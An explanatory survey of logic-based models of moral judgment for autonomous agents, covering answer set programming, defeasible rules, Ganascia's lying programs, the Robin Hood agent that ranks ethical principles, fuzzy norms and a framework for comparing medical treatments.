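# Logic-Based Models of Moral Judgment for Autonomous Agents

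## How rules in a logic program can yield a moral judgment

Logic-based models of moral judgment are computer programs that derive a verdict on an action from an explicit moral theory. A designer writes the facts of a situation, the effects of the available actions and the theory as logical formulas. A general-purpose program called a solver then works out which actions are permissible. The models belong to machine ethics, the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to give autonomous agents, such as robots and software assistants, the ability to make moral decisions. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) divides the field into top-down approaches, which implement a chosen ethical theory, and bottom-up approaches, in which agents learn moral behaviour. Most logic-based models are top-down, although some researchers use logic to learn rules from examples.

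Builders of these models want premises that people can read and dispute, and inferences that people can check. They also want an agent to be able to explain its decisions when asked, such as why it refused a request, with an answer computed from the same rules as the decision. Dyoub and colleagues argue that verified good behaviour is not enough to justify trust in an agent unless the agent can also explain its decisions, and they favour logical rules because humans understand them easily. The drawback is that somebody has to write everything down. A model's success therefore depends on how much its designer must specify by hand, whether the same machinery can serve rival moral theories, and how long a verdict takes to compute.

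### Facts, rules and answer sets

A logic program is a set of rules of the form "head if body", from which a solver derives what holds. In the six lines below, a person can lie or tell the truth. Lying is impermissible by default, except when it prevents a murder.

```
action(lie).
action(truth).
deceives(lie).
impermissible(A) :- deceives(A), not excused(A).
excused(A) :- prevents(A, murder).
permissible(A) :- action(A), not impermissible(A).
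```

The first three lines are facts, which are rules without conditions. In the other lines, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and the capital letter A is a variable that stands for anything the program mentions. The word "not" expresses negation as failure, so "not excused(A)" holds when the program gives no way to derive that A has an excuse. This is weaker than proof that A has none. The primer *Answer Set Programming* (Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, 2009) illustrates this with a program that lists Dilbert as a man and counts every man as single unless he is a husband. The program gives no way to derive that Dilbert is a husband, so it counts him as single.

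Solvers work on rules without variables. A program called a grounder therefore first replaces each variable by every constant, a step known as grounding. The constants here are lie, truth and murder, so the three rules with a variable have nine variable-free instances. Most of these can never apply. For example, no rule or fact yields deceives(truth), so the instance that would make telling the truth impermissible is idle. Kaufmann, Leone and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding and Solving in Answer Set Programming*, describe how modern grounders build up from the facts and skip idle instances. That leaves three:

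```
impermissible(lie) :- deceives(lie), not excused(lie).
permissible(lie) :- action(lie), not impermissible(lie).
permissible(truth) :- action(truth), not impermissible(truth).
```

An answer set, or stable model, is a set of conclusions that the program supports and that is consistent with its assumptions about what cannot be derived. *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) defines it by a test on a guessed set of statements, the candidate. The test first deletes every ground rule with a condition "not x" where x is in the candidate, because that condition fails. It then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, because those conditions hold. The simplified program, called the "reduct", contains no negation, so it has one smallest set of conclusions, found by starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears.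 If that set equals the candidate, the candidate is an answer set.

One candidate consists of the three facts, impermissible(lie) and permissible(truth). Because it contains impermissible(lie), the rule for permissible(lie) is removed. It contains neither excused(lie) nor impermissible(truth), so the other two rules lose their "not" conditions and become "impermissible(lie) if deceives(lie)" and "permissible(truth) if action(truth)". Applied to the facts, these rules yield exactly impermissible(lie) and permissible(truth). Together with the facts, these conclusions match the candidate, and the verdict is that the person may tell the truth and may not lie.

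The three facts together with excused(lie), permissible(lie) and permissible(truth) form a more lenient candidate. It is consistent with every rule, but an answer set can include an excuse only if the program's facts or rules support it. No rule derives excused(lie) from the facts, so the check returns a set without it and the candidate fails.

Now add one fact:

```
prevents(lie, murder).
```

The grounder produces a further instance, "excused(lie) if prevents(lie, murder)", so the lie is now excused and the rule that made it impermissible no longer applies. The new information has removed an earlier conclusion without any change to the rules. The new answer set contains the four facts plus excused(lie), permissible(lie) and permissible(truth).

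The example also shows how much the program's judgments depend on its specification. Telling the truth remains permissible even if it leads the murderer to the victim, because no rule makes the permissibility of a truthful answer depend on its effects. If the designer leaves out the fact deceives(lie), the lie becomes permissible without any excuse, because the last rule permits whatever the program does not show to be impermissible.

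This program has exactly one answer set because its negations are not circular, so a solver can determine what has an excuse, then what is impermissible, then what is permissible. With circular negation, the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" have two answer sets, one with p and one with q, while the single rule "p if not p" has none. A moral specification can therefore leave a dilemma unresolved or have no answer set at all. When there are several answer sets, Eiter and colleagues distinguish cautious consequences, which hold in all of them, from brave ones, which hold in at least one. Answer set programming (ASP) makes use of multiple answer sets by having a programmer state a problem as a logic program whose answer sets are the solutions.

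### Why moral rules need a logic that allows retraction

Reasoning is defeasible when the reasoner may withdraw a conclusion after learning more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001, revised 2024) gives the standard example. A reasoner who is told that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

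Everyday moral rules are like the rule about birds. "Do not lie" holds other things being equal, and no one can list every exception in advance. Suppose a designer writes in classical logic that every deceptive action is impermissible and that no action that prevents a murder is impermissible. If a lie prevents a murder, the two rules contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. The designer could instead write that every deceptive action without an excuse is impermissible. This removes the contradiction, but proving that an ordinary lie is impermissible now requires proving that it has no excuse, and the premises don't establish that.

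Classical logic can produce the right verdict if each "if" is replaced with "if and only if". An action then has an excuse if and only if it prevents a murder, and it prevents a murder if and only if it appears on a certain list, which starts out empty. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that ASP solvers use such a translation internally, with extra formulas to exclude conclusions that support only each other. The translation gives the same answers for the six-line program, but the designer must replace the list when new information arrives instead of simply adding a fact. The main advantages of defeasible logic are therefore convenience and easier maintenance, which are considerable when there are hundreds of rules and the world keeps changing.

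A logic program also needs a way to settle conflicts between default rules. Under the encyclopedia's Specificity Principle, a rule with a more specific condition overrides a more general one, so "penguins usually do not fly" beats "birds usually fly". *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents* applies this idea to morality, describing a "common sense ethic" as a system of conflicting rules in which the most specific one governs the situation. In the six-line program, the designer has written this priority in by hand with the condition "not excused(A)". In some conflicts, neither rule is more specific. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, the rules don't determine whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. A sceptical reasoner draws neither conclusion, while a credulous one treats each as a position that a rational person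 could hold.

Defeasibility makes a program's reasoning harder to check. Adding a conclusion the program already yields, as one would use a lemma in a proof, can change what else follows. Eiter and colleagues show this with a program that has the rules "b if not c", "c if not b", "a if not a" and "a if b", and whose only answer set is {a, b}. Adding a as a fact creates a second answer set, {a, c}, so b is no longer certain. This does not happen in programs without circular negation.

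### Ganascia's models of lying

*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) is an early use of answer sets for moral theory. It takes up an eighteenth-century dispute between Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant. Kant held that you must tell the truth even when a murderer asks where your friend is hiding and the friend is in your house. Constant disagreed. Ganascia wrote one program for each of them and another for Aristotle, and ran them on the solver smodels.

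In the Aristotelian program, a person may choose an action that serves the goal at hand unless the action is unjust. Whether it is unjust depends on how its worst consequence compares with the worst consequences of the alternatives. The designer supplies the consequences and a relation "worse" between them. If the designer states only that lying and murder are both bad, the person lies in half of the answer sets and tells the truth in the other half. If the designer adds that murder is worse than lying, no answer set remains in which the person tells the truth. Ganascia points out that nothing in the framework justifies this preference, which comes from the designer.

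The Kantian program drops the relation "worse". Under its central rule, everybody adopts whatever maxim "I" adopt about answering questions. Other rules make anyone whose maxim is to lie untrustworthy, and require that an ideal society contain at least one person whom others can trust. If "I" adopt lying, everyone does and nobody can be trusted, so the program rules out the maxim and the murderer gets a truthful answer. No one has to rank lies against murders, but Ganascia concedes that many people will reject the result.

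Constant held that there are many principles of varying generality and that the most specific one applies. Ganascia's program for this view keeps a duty to tell the truth but cancels it when the listener does not deserve the truth. A listener does not deserve it if the worst consequence of telling it is worse than lying. Every answer set now contains the lie. Ganascia sees it as a merit that nobody has explicitly ranked lying above denouncing a friend. This seems generous, because the preference is still in the program, only less conspicuously. The rule about desert depends on the relation "worse", and a default in the earlier program makes murder worse than anything not listed as an exception.

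The method is meant, in part, to let anyone trace how a judgment is derived. *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, a companion paper, says that such formalisation also clarifies assumptions and helps to compare rival theories rigorously, because solvers can derive their consequences automatically.

A program can have readable rules and still do very little moral reasoning. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) make this criticism of earlier programs in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. One of those programs prohibited intentional killing but relied on the programmer to state whether each particular action was an intentional killing. The six-line program has the same weakness, because prevents(lie, murder) is an input and the solver does not derive why the lie would prevent the murder. Berreby and colleagues propose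 separating a model of actions and causes, which contains no ethics, from the moral theory applied to it, so that the program does the moral reasoning instead of the programmer.

### The good, the right and double effect

A designer can write a moral theory in two separate parts. A theory of the good defines what makes outcomes or actions valuable, such as happiness or respect for people's rights. A theory of the right defines what an agent may or should do, given what is valuable. The same theory of the good can support several theories of the right. For example, two people may agree on which outcomes are better but disagree on whether one may lie to bring them about.

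Consequentialism holds that an action is right if it brings about a good state of affairs, or the best one available. Consequentialists differ over what counts as good. For utilitarians it is the happiness or well-being of all sentient beings, and for ethical egoists it is the agent's own interest. Deontology holds that the moral value of an action lies at least partly in the action itself, usually in whether it is obligatory or prohibited. A deontologist may therefore condemn a lie that has excellent results. In a logic program, a consequentialist rule needs a value for every relevant outcome as input, while a flat prohibition needs only a way to recognise the forbidden act.

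The doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Thomas Aquinas, combines the two. It applies to an action with both a good and a bad effect that the agent foresees, and permits the action, in the version that Berreby and colleagues use, when four conditions hold:

1. The action in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
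3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine gives special permission to cause grave harms, such as death, as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but generally prohibits causing them as a means to that end.

Philosophers test the doctrine of double effect on stories about a runaway trolley. These cases go back to Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), and Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gave the switch case its usual form. In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy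 man off a bridge over the track so that his body stops the trolley.

Each rescue kills one person and saves five. A consequentialist who counts only lives approves of both, and a flat prohibition on killing rules out both. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes them. At the switch, the death is a side effect, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. On the footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley, so the harm to him is the means. Saptawijaya and Pereira report in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality* that researchers have used the doctrine to explain why people from very different populations give similar answers to such cases. In a simple test that Thomson discusses, an agent uses the victim if the agent could not have saved the five had that one person vanished beforehand. She thought the test too simple as it stood, but it indicates what a solver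 would need. The same number of people live and die in both cases, so a program must also represent which event causes which to tell them apart.

### How hard a verdict can be to compute

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. They usually consider yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this plan permissible?", and call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. The formulas in the examples below consist of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not".

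| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time | Can one travel from station A to station B on this rail network? |
| NP | Questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check | Can some choice of values make this formula true? (The proof is the choice.) |
| co-NP | Questions whose "no" answers have short proofs that are quick to check | Is this formula true under every choice of values? (One counterexample refutes it.) |
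| Σ2p | Questions of the form "Is there an X such that, for every Y, a quick check succeeds?", with X and Y both short | Can one set the first half of the variables so that the formula is true however someone else sets the rest? |
| PSPACE | Questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | Does any sequence of actions, of any length, lead from this situation to that goal, if a list of true-or-false facts describes each situation? |

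A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently. It is therefore among the hardest problems in the class, and an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for all the others. P lies within both NP and co-NP, which lie within Σ2p, which lies within PSPACE. Most researchers believe that these classes differ, but whether P equals NP remains open.

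The answer-set check described earlier closely fits this scheme. For a ground program without circular negation, a solver finds the single answer set in time proportional to the program's length. Eiter and colleagues report that if circular negation is allowed, deciding whether any answer set exists is NP-complete. A solver can quickly confirm a correct guess by simplifying the rules and comparing the result with the guess, but no known method always finds an answer set efficiently. Deciding whether a verdict holds in every answer set is a co-NP question, since one answer set without the verdict refutes it.

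These results are stated in terms of the program's size after grounding, which can be far larger than the program the designer wrote. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a rule with n variables and two constants that can replace them. It has 2ⁿ ground instances, so with twenty variables one rule becomes more than a million before solving starts.

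## A Robin Hood agent that ranks ethical principles

Ganascia wrote a separate program for each philosopher, so each program judged actions by one theory. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a single agent several ethical principles and a ranking of them. An ethical principle is a test, such as double effect, that sorts actions into permissible and impermissible. If one principle cannot separate two options, the agent can consult another. In a multi-agent system, where several autonomous programs act in a shared environment, an agent may also need to assess others' conduct to choose whom to cooperate with. Cointe and colleagues use one process to judge both the agent's own options and other agents' conduct, and illustrate it in ASP with characters from the Robin Hood legend.

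### Four steps from a situation to a verdict

The process begins with awareness, which turns the state of the world into the agent's beliefs and desires. Evaluation then determines which actions are feasible and which are desirable. The designer describes every action by its conditions and consequences. An action is feasible if the agent's beliefs satisfy the conditions, and desirable if the agent wants to perform it or wants one of its consequences.

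The goodness step then applies the agent's theory of the good, which consists of value supports and moral rules. A value support states which action promotes a moral value, and in which circumstances. It has the form ⟨⟨a, w⟩, v⟩, where a is an action, w a set of beliefs and desires, and v the value. The paper gives these examples:

- ⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩: giving to an agent α promotes generosity if the giver believes that α is poor.
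- ⟨⟨tell(α, φ), {belief(φ)}⟩, honesty⟩: telling α a statement φ promotes honesty if the speaker believes φ.

A value can have several supports. For example, honesty might also cover speaking up when the agent thinks someone else's belief is false, because silence can mislead.

A moral rule labels an action or a value as good or bad in a given situation. It has the form ⟨w, ⟨a, v⟩, m⟩, where m is the label and an underscore marks a slot that the rule leaves open:

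- ⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩: killing a human is immoral.
- ⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩: being honest with a liar is quite good.

Because supports and rules are separate, two agents can agree on what counts as honest and still disagree about when honesty is good. Cointe and colleagues hold that these forms can express all three classical families of moral theory. They express virtue ethics with general rules about values, deontology with specific rules about actions, and consequentialism with rules about states and consequences. The claim about consequentialism is the weakest. Their example of a consequentialist rule is an article of the French code of medical ethics that tells physicians to avoid acts likely to discredit their profession. That rule mentions a consequence, but a utilitarian would also have to compare the outcomes of all available actions, which a rule that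 labels one action at a time does not do.

The final step, rightness, applies the theory of the right. Each ethical principle returns true or false for every action, based on what is feasible, desirable and moral. The agent then uses its ethical preferences, a ranking of the principles, to select the rightful actions.

### Why Robin gives to Paul

The Robin Hood program leaves out the awareness step, since its authors typed the beliefs in by hand. With some names shortened, its central facts and rules for Robin are these:

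```
poor(paul).
rich(prince_john).
-poor(robin_hood).
wants(robin_hood, court, marian).
wants(robin_hood, steal, B) :- agent(B), rich(B).
feasible(A, give, B) :- agent(A), agent(B), A != B, not poor(A).
generous(A, give, B) :- agent(A), agent(B), A != B.
moral(A, X, B) :- generous(A, X, B), poor(B).
```

The minus sign means that a statement is false, which is stronger than "not", and "!=" means "differs from". Robin wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. Anyone who is not known to be poor can give. The value support here is looser than the one in the tuple, because any gift to another person counts as generous. The requirement that the recipient be poor is now in the moral rule, so only generosity towards the poor is moral.

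Robin has 11 feasible actions. He can give to Paul, Little John, Marian, Prince John or Peter, steal from any of these except Paul, court Marian, or wait. Six principles sort these actions. The paper prints the code for the first principle, and *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), a report from the same project, describes the others in words.

| Principle, most preferred first | What it requires of a feasible action | Actions that satisfy it |
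|---|---|---|
| perfAct | Moral and desired, with nothing immoral or undesired about it | None |
| dutNR | Moral but not desired, and not immoral | Give to Paul |
| desNR | Desired and not immoral | Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |
| dutFst | Moral and not immoral | Give to Paul |
| nR | Neither immoral nor undesired | All 11 |
| desFst | Desired | Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |

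The table describes desFst differently from the project report. Boissier and colleagues define desFst as covering every feasible action that is not undesirable, which would allow all 11 actions, but in their results only the three that Robin desires pass.

Two rules turn this table into a decision. Leaving out the target of each action, they amount to the following:

```
outranked(P, A) :- prefers(A, Q, P), satisfies(Q, A, Y).
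rightful(A, X) :- satisfies(P, A, X), not outranked(P, A).
```

A principle is outranked if some action satisfies another principle that the agent prefers to it. An action is rightful if it satisfies a principle that is not outranked. No action satisfies perfAct, so dutNR is the highest-ranked principle that any action satisfies, and desNR and every principle below it are outranked. Only giving to Paul satisfies dutNR, so Robin gives to Paul and does not steal from Prince John.

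The verdict depends heavily on the order. If Robin preferred desNR to dutNR, the program would return three rightful actions, the two thefts and the courtship, and could not choose among them. The designer sets this order, as with the ranking of murder and lying in Ganascia's Aristotelian program, and nothing in the model justifies it.

The program also represents the world very coarsely. In its list of consequences, a single gift makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. If the program updated Robin's beliefs to match and ran again, Robin would be too poor to give anything and would want to rob Paul. This never comes up because the model evaluates only one immediate action at a time.

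The ASP program also cannot handle moral conflict. The code for perfAct checks separately that an action is moral and that it is not immoral, as if an action could be both moral and immoral. But the program writes "immoral" as "moral" with a minus sign, and an ASP solver rejects any candidate that contains both a statement and its minus-signed opposite. If one of Robin's rules made an action moral and another made it immoral, the whole program would have no answer set, so the principles could not be used to resolve the conflict.

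### How Robin judges Little John

Suppose Little John has given something to Peter. Robin can judge this without knowing anything about Little John's beliefs or morals, which Cointe and colleagues call blind judgment. The program checks whether the action is rightful for Robin. Only giving to Paul is, and Robin believes that Peter is rich, so Robin judges Little John to be unethical.

If Robin learns that Little John believes Peter is poor and Paul is rich, the program replaces Robin's beliefs with Little John's and keeps Robin's own values, principles and preferences. Giving to Peter then satisfies dutNR, and the verdict changes to ethical. Cointe and colleagues describe two other forms of partly informed judgment. A judge can use the other agent's theory of the good, as when a layperson assesses a physician by the medical code, or use the other agent's principles and ranking to see how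 that agent reconciles its desires with its morals. With complete information, Robin can reproduce Little John's entire reasoning and check whether Little John met his own standards.

This is a real improvement over programs that can judge only their own actions, and the change of verdict matches how people treat honest mistakes. However, the test is crude. The program treats an action as "ethical" if Robin would have done it, and derives "unethical" by negation as failure whenever it cannot derive "ethical". If Little John had waited, the blind verdict would still have been "unethical", although waiting harms nobody. The program has no category for conduct that is acceptable but not the best available. It also does not check whether a mistaken belief was reasonable, so it acquits both a careless and a careful Little John. The model does not cover how the judge finds out what others believe.

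In later work the same researchers turned single verdicts into a record. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, have an agent compute an "image" of another agent from the actions it has observed:

image = (total weight of the actions that conform to the judge's ethics) / (total weight of all the actions judged)

An agent seen making three proper gifts of weight 1 and committing one theft of weight 2 would score 3/5. The judge converts the score into a label and uses it to decide whether to trust the other agent. Moral rules can also label the act of granting trust, so a designer can make an agent lenient or unforgiving. In a simulated financial market, the images converged on values that fitted the ethics the researchers had given each agent.

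### The fugitive and the missing tie-break

Cointe and colleagues also return to the case Kant and Constant disagreed about. In their version, A is the fugitive, B the host and C the murderer, who now threatens to kill B too if B does not cooperate. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B wants to avoid trouble with C. B has three principles, preferring P3 to P2 and P2 to P1.

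| Action | P3: satisfy double effect | P2: avoid whatever a moral rule forbids | P1: do what is possible and has a moral rule or a desire in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for P1 and P2 follow fairly directly from the story, but those for double effect do not follow from anything in the model, and the paper stipulates them. Presumably the lie fails because lying is bad in itself, which violates the doctrine's first condition. But telling the truth passes, although it leads the murderer to A. The fourth condition requires a proportionately grave reason for permitting that death. B's reason is C's threat, so at best B is weighing one life against another. One could also argue that B escapes the threat by handing A over, which would make the harm to A a means and violate the third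 condition. A defender might answer that B intends only to speak honestly and that the killing is C's own act. A program would have to represent intentions and causes to settle the question. The value supports and moral rules represent neither, so this example is open to the criticism that Berreby and colleagues made of earlier programs, that the programmer did the moral reasoning.

Truth and refusal both satisfy B's most preferred principle. Cointe and colleagues break the tie lexicographically, comparing the two actions on each principle in order of preference until they differ. Refusal also satisfies P2 and truth does not, so B should refuse.

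The printed ASP rules do not carry out this comparison. Under them an action is rightful as soon as it satisfies a principle that is not outranked, and nothing outranks P3. Applied to B's table, they return both "tell the truth" and "refuse". The Robin Hood example hides the gap, because only one action satisfies the highest principle in use. A lexicographic comparison takes three rules (the agent's name is left out here):

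```
behind(Y, X, P) :- prefers(Q, P), satisfies(Q, X), action(Y), not satisfies(Q, Y).
beaten(X) :- satisfies(P, Y), action(X), not satisfies(P, X), not behind(Y, X, P).
rightful(X) :- action(X), not beaten(X).
```

Y beats X if Y satisfies some principle that X fails, unless X satisfies a more preferred principle that Y fails. With these rules, B refuses to answer and Robin still gives to Paul.

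A French journal version, *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017), changes both the example and the code. Its agents combine beliefs, desires and intentions. B will now die in A's place if B refuses, and the paper drops double effect. B's moral rules forbid lying and endangering others. All three actions satisfy the preferred principle, which requires support from at least one moral rule or desire. Only refusal satisfies the second, which forbids breaking any moral rule, so the text again recommends refusal.

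The new code blocks an action under a principle P only if some other action satisfies a more preferred principle and fails P. This rule is still not lexicographic. Nothing ranks above B's first principle, so truth, lie and refusal would all pass. The revised rule would do worse than the old one on Robin's table, where every action satisfies nR. No action there can satisfy a higher principle while failing nR, so all 11 would count as rightful, including waiting and giving to Prince John. The error is easy to repair, but it shows that readable rules do not guarantee that a program matches its description.

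### What a generic model is supposed to gain

In a generic model, the reasoning machinery stays fixed while designers exchange the values, rules and principles. Nine of the rules printed for Robin Hood belong to this machinery. They derive what is desirable, feasible and moral, order the principles, select the rightful actions and judge others. Everything else belongs to the specification, including the facts, the effects of actions and the ranking of principles. A later comparison of medical treatments under eight principles goes much further in exchanging these parts.

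Cointe and colleagues argue for such a model by pointing to weaknesses in the alternatives. One alternative is to hard-code ethics, as when engineers analyse in advance the situations an armed drone may meet and build in the rules of engagement. This can be safe and direct, but the program does not represent the moral concepts behind its rules, so two such agents cannot compare their ethics, and agents with different goals and principles will find it hard to cooperate. Learning from expert judgments of cases has a similar drawback in their view, since the agent's moral knowledge stays implicit and its behaviour is not guaranteed. Earlier logic programs such as Ganascia's do make a theory of the right explicit, but they judge each option by a single principle and usually treat the theory of the good only as a parameter.

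Little John's case supports the central claim on a small scale. When beliefs, values and principles sit in separate parts of the program, an agent can swap one part for another agent's and see whether the verdict changes. However, this compares only verdicts. Two agents may recommend the same action for very different reasons, and the model has no measure of how much their ethics differ. Cointe and colleagues list such a measure as future work.

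There is also some evidence that the model works in another domain. For the 2017 journal version, Cointe and colleagues rebuilt it on a platform for multi-agent programming and had agents trade shares. They drew the moral rules from published guidance on ethical consumption. Buying shares in a producer of nuclear energy counted against promoting renewable energy but in favour of fighting climate change, so the same purchase was both moral and immoral. The program could express this conflict because "moral" and "immoral" were now separate labels. The researchers ran ten 30-minute simulations with ten ethical traders, ten traders without ethics and 50 that placed random orders. Ethical trading involved no shares in the electricity company EDF, which the agents associated with nuclear power, and nearly half of it was in Legrand, whose label gave the agents a moral reason to trade its shares.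 These results follow from the rules the researchers entered. They show that the judgment process can steer decisions in a running system, but they do not show whether an investor would agree with the morals.

Another claimed advantage is that people who are not AI specialists could configure such agents more easily, but the 2016 paper does not test this. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar suggestion. It uses judging agents to guide learning agents in an energy grid, and describes the judges as accessible proxies for stakeholders without expertise. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a longer account of the same line of work, is more cautious. It notes that doctors found the rules of the medical expert system Mycin hard to understand, although Mycin could display every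 rule it had used. It suggests that diagrams of arguments and counterarguments might suit lay users better, but says this is also untested. Specialists wrote the faulty tie-break, which also counts against the claim.

### From yes-or-no verdicts to degrees

Cointe and colleagues concede that their model is purely qualitative. A designer can introduce labels such as "quite good", but desires, capabilities and rightfulness have no degrees. They also call their principles naive and say that philosophers' theories need more precise definitions. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) repeats both criticisms, and the 2017 journal version adds that the model ignores uncertainty about consequences and does not reason about causes.

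The lack of degrees caused a practical problem in the energy grid, where each judging agent held one moral value and labelled every component of a learner's action as moral, immoral or neutral. The judge's score was the number of "moral" labels divided by the total number of "moral" and "immoral" labels, and the learner's reward was the average score over the judges. Suppose a household's energy use counts as moral only if it is at most 10% above average. A learner that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% has improved, but its label stays the same, so its reward does not reflect the improvement. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* suggests fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, as a possible remedy.

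In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) apply fuzzy logic to a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should comply if the user is dressed. Otherwise, it should keep the curtains closed unless the user is highly distressed. Neither "dressed" nor "highly distressed" has a sharp boundary. To define "dressed", the user gives each type of garment a score between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold for the total. With 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers and a threshold of 0.8, a user wearing both reaches 0.9 and counts as dressed. Socks score 0.1, and wearing a second pair does not raise the total.

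For distress, the robot measures blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature and takes the user's age into account. It computes how well the readings fit categories such as "high heart rate" or "old", and a reading can partly fit two categories at once. Each fuzzy rule links a combination of categories to a level of distress, with typical values of 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The weight w of a rule is the fit of its worst-fitting condition, and the distress score is the weighted average of the levels D:

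score = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the example the score is 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold for high distress at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed. They justify the threshold by saying that high distress dominates above it. Under their formula, however, if only the rules for medium and high distress apply, high distress dominates only above 0.65. At 0.635, the rules for medium distress carry 55% of the weight (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635). An equally defensible threshold, such as 0.65, would have kept the curtains closed.

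The fuzzy version captures degrees in the conditions of a norm, but the decision is still a yes or a no that depends on a number somebody chose. The fuzzy version also makes the specification longer. For a single rule about curtains, the designer must define three categories for each of four inputs and assign a level of distress to all 81 combinations.

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, propose to keep norms as yes-or-no constraints and to use values for matters of degree. Norms determine which actions are acceptable, and the agent chooses the acceptable action that scores highest on its values. In the 2017 version of the fugitive story, the bans on lying and on endangering others leave refusal as B's only acceptable action, so B's values play no role. If a further norm obliged B to answer, no action would be acceptable, and B would use its values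 to determine which norm to override in that situation. This gives a designer a principled way to include both norms and values, whereas Robin's principles mix duties and desires in an order that looks rather arbitrary. So far, however, the proposal is a sketch. Hard cases depend on how several values are combined into one score and how exactly values override norms, and Sileno and Zurek leave both open.

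Strict rankings are also still in use. *Springdrift* (2026), a software framework for running agents based on language models, sorts norms into fixed levels and lets the higher level prevail in a conflict. Ethical norms rank above legal ones, and etiquette comes near the bottom. Each norm also has one of three strengths: required, ought or indifferent. This makes the outcomes of conflicts predictable, but the designer's order can again be questionable, as it is here in placing prudential norms above physical safety.

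Another drawback of a ranking is that a slight preference under the top principle overrides even the strongest objection under a lower one. *Accounting for Context* (2026) avoids this by weighting moral theories with credences, or degrees of confidence, that vary with the context. In its example, a robot chooses between two rooms. Utilitarianism gives the left room 1 point and the right room 0, while a deontological theory gives them 0 and 3. For the left room, the credences are 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in the deontological theory. For the right room, they are 0.6 and 0.4. The left room therefore scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 and the right room 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot goes right. This method works only if a point means the same in both theories. If the deontological theory had given the right room 0.3 points instead of 3, that room would have scored 0.12 and the robot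 would have gone left.

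## A choice between three medical treatments under eight ethical principles

The Robin Hood program can exchange one agent's beliefs for another's, but it always applies the same principles and looks only one step ahead. The framework of Berreby and colleagues simulates chains of events, judges each action under eight principles, and lets a designer replace the theory of the good without changing the rest. Its main example is a doctor's choice between three experimental treatments. Their program gives a separate verdict under each principle and does not rank the principles, so the doctor would still have to decide which one to follow.

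### From facts to verdicts in four models

The framework has four models. The first two describe what happens and why, and the other two contain the moral theory.

| Model | What the designer writes for each case | What the model passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The initial situation, the available actions, and the preconditions and effects of events | A record of what happens and what is true at each moment |
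| Causal | Nothing further | A list of which events each event brought about |
| Good | Values or rights, their weights, and the events that promote or violate them | A weight for each event |
| Right | For some principles, the aim of an action or the general rule it falls under | A verdict on each action under each principle |

This separation goes back to a program about trolley cases by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*. They objected that when a program mixes facts and ethics, each new dilemma needs its own program, even if the dilemma closely resembles an old one.

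The action model uses a version of the event calculus, a method for reasoning about change that Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes the world with "fluents", which are properties whose truth can change over time. Events make fluents true or false, and fluents serve as preconditions for further events. An action occurs if its preconditions hold and the agent performs it, while an "automatic event", such as a patient's recovery, occurs as soon as its preconditions hold. The program simulates each action separately and can then compare the results.

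In the causal model, an event causes the fluents it makes true, and a fluent causes the events that have it as a precondition, if those events occur. Chains of these links connect an action to its more distant consequences. This model is enough for the medical example, but trolley cases require richer accounts of causation.

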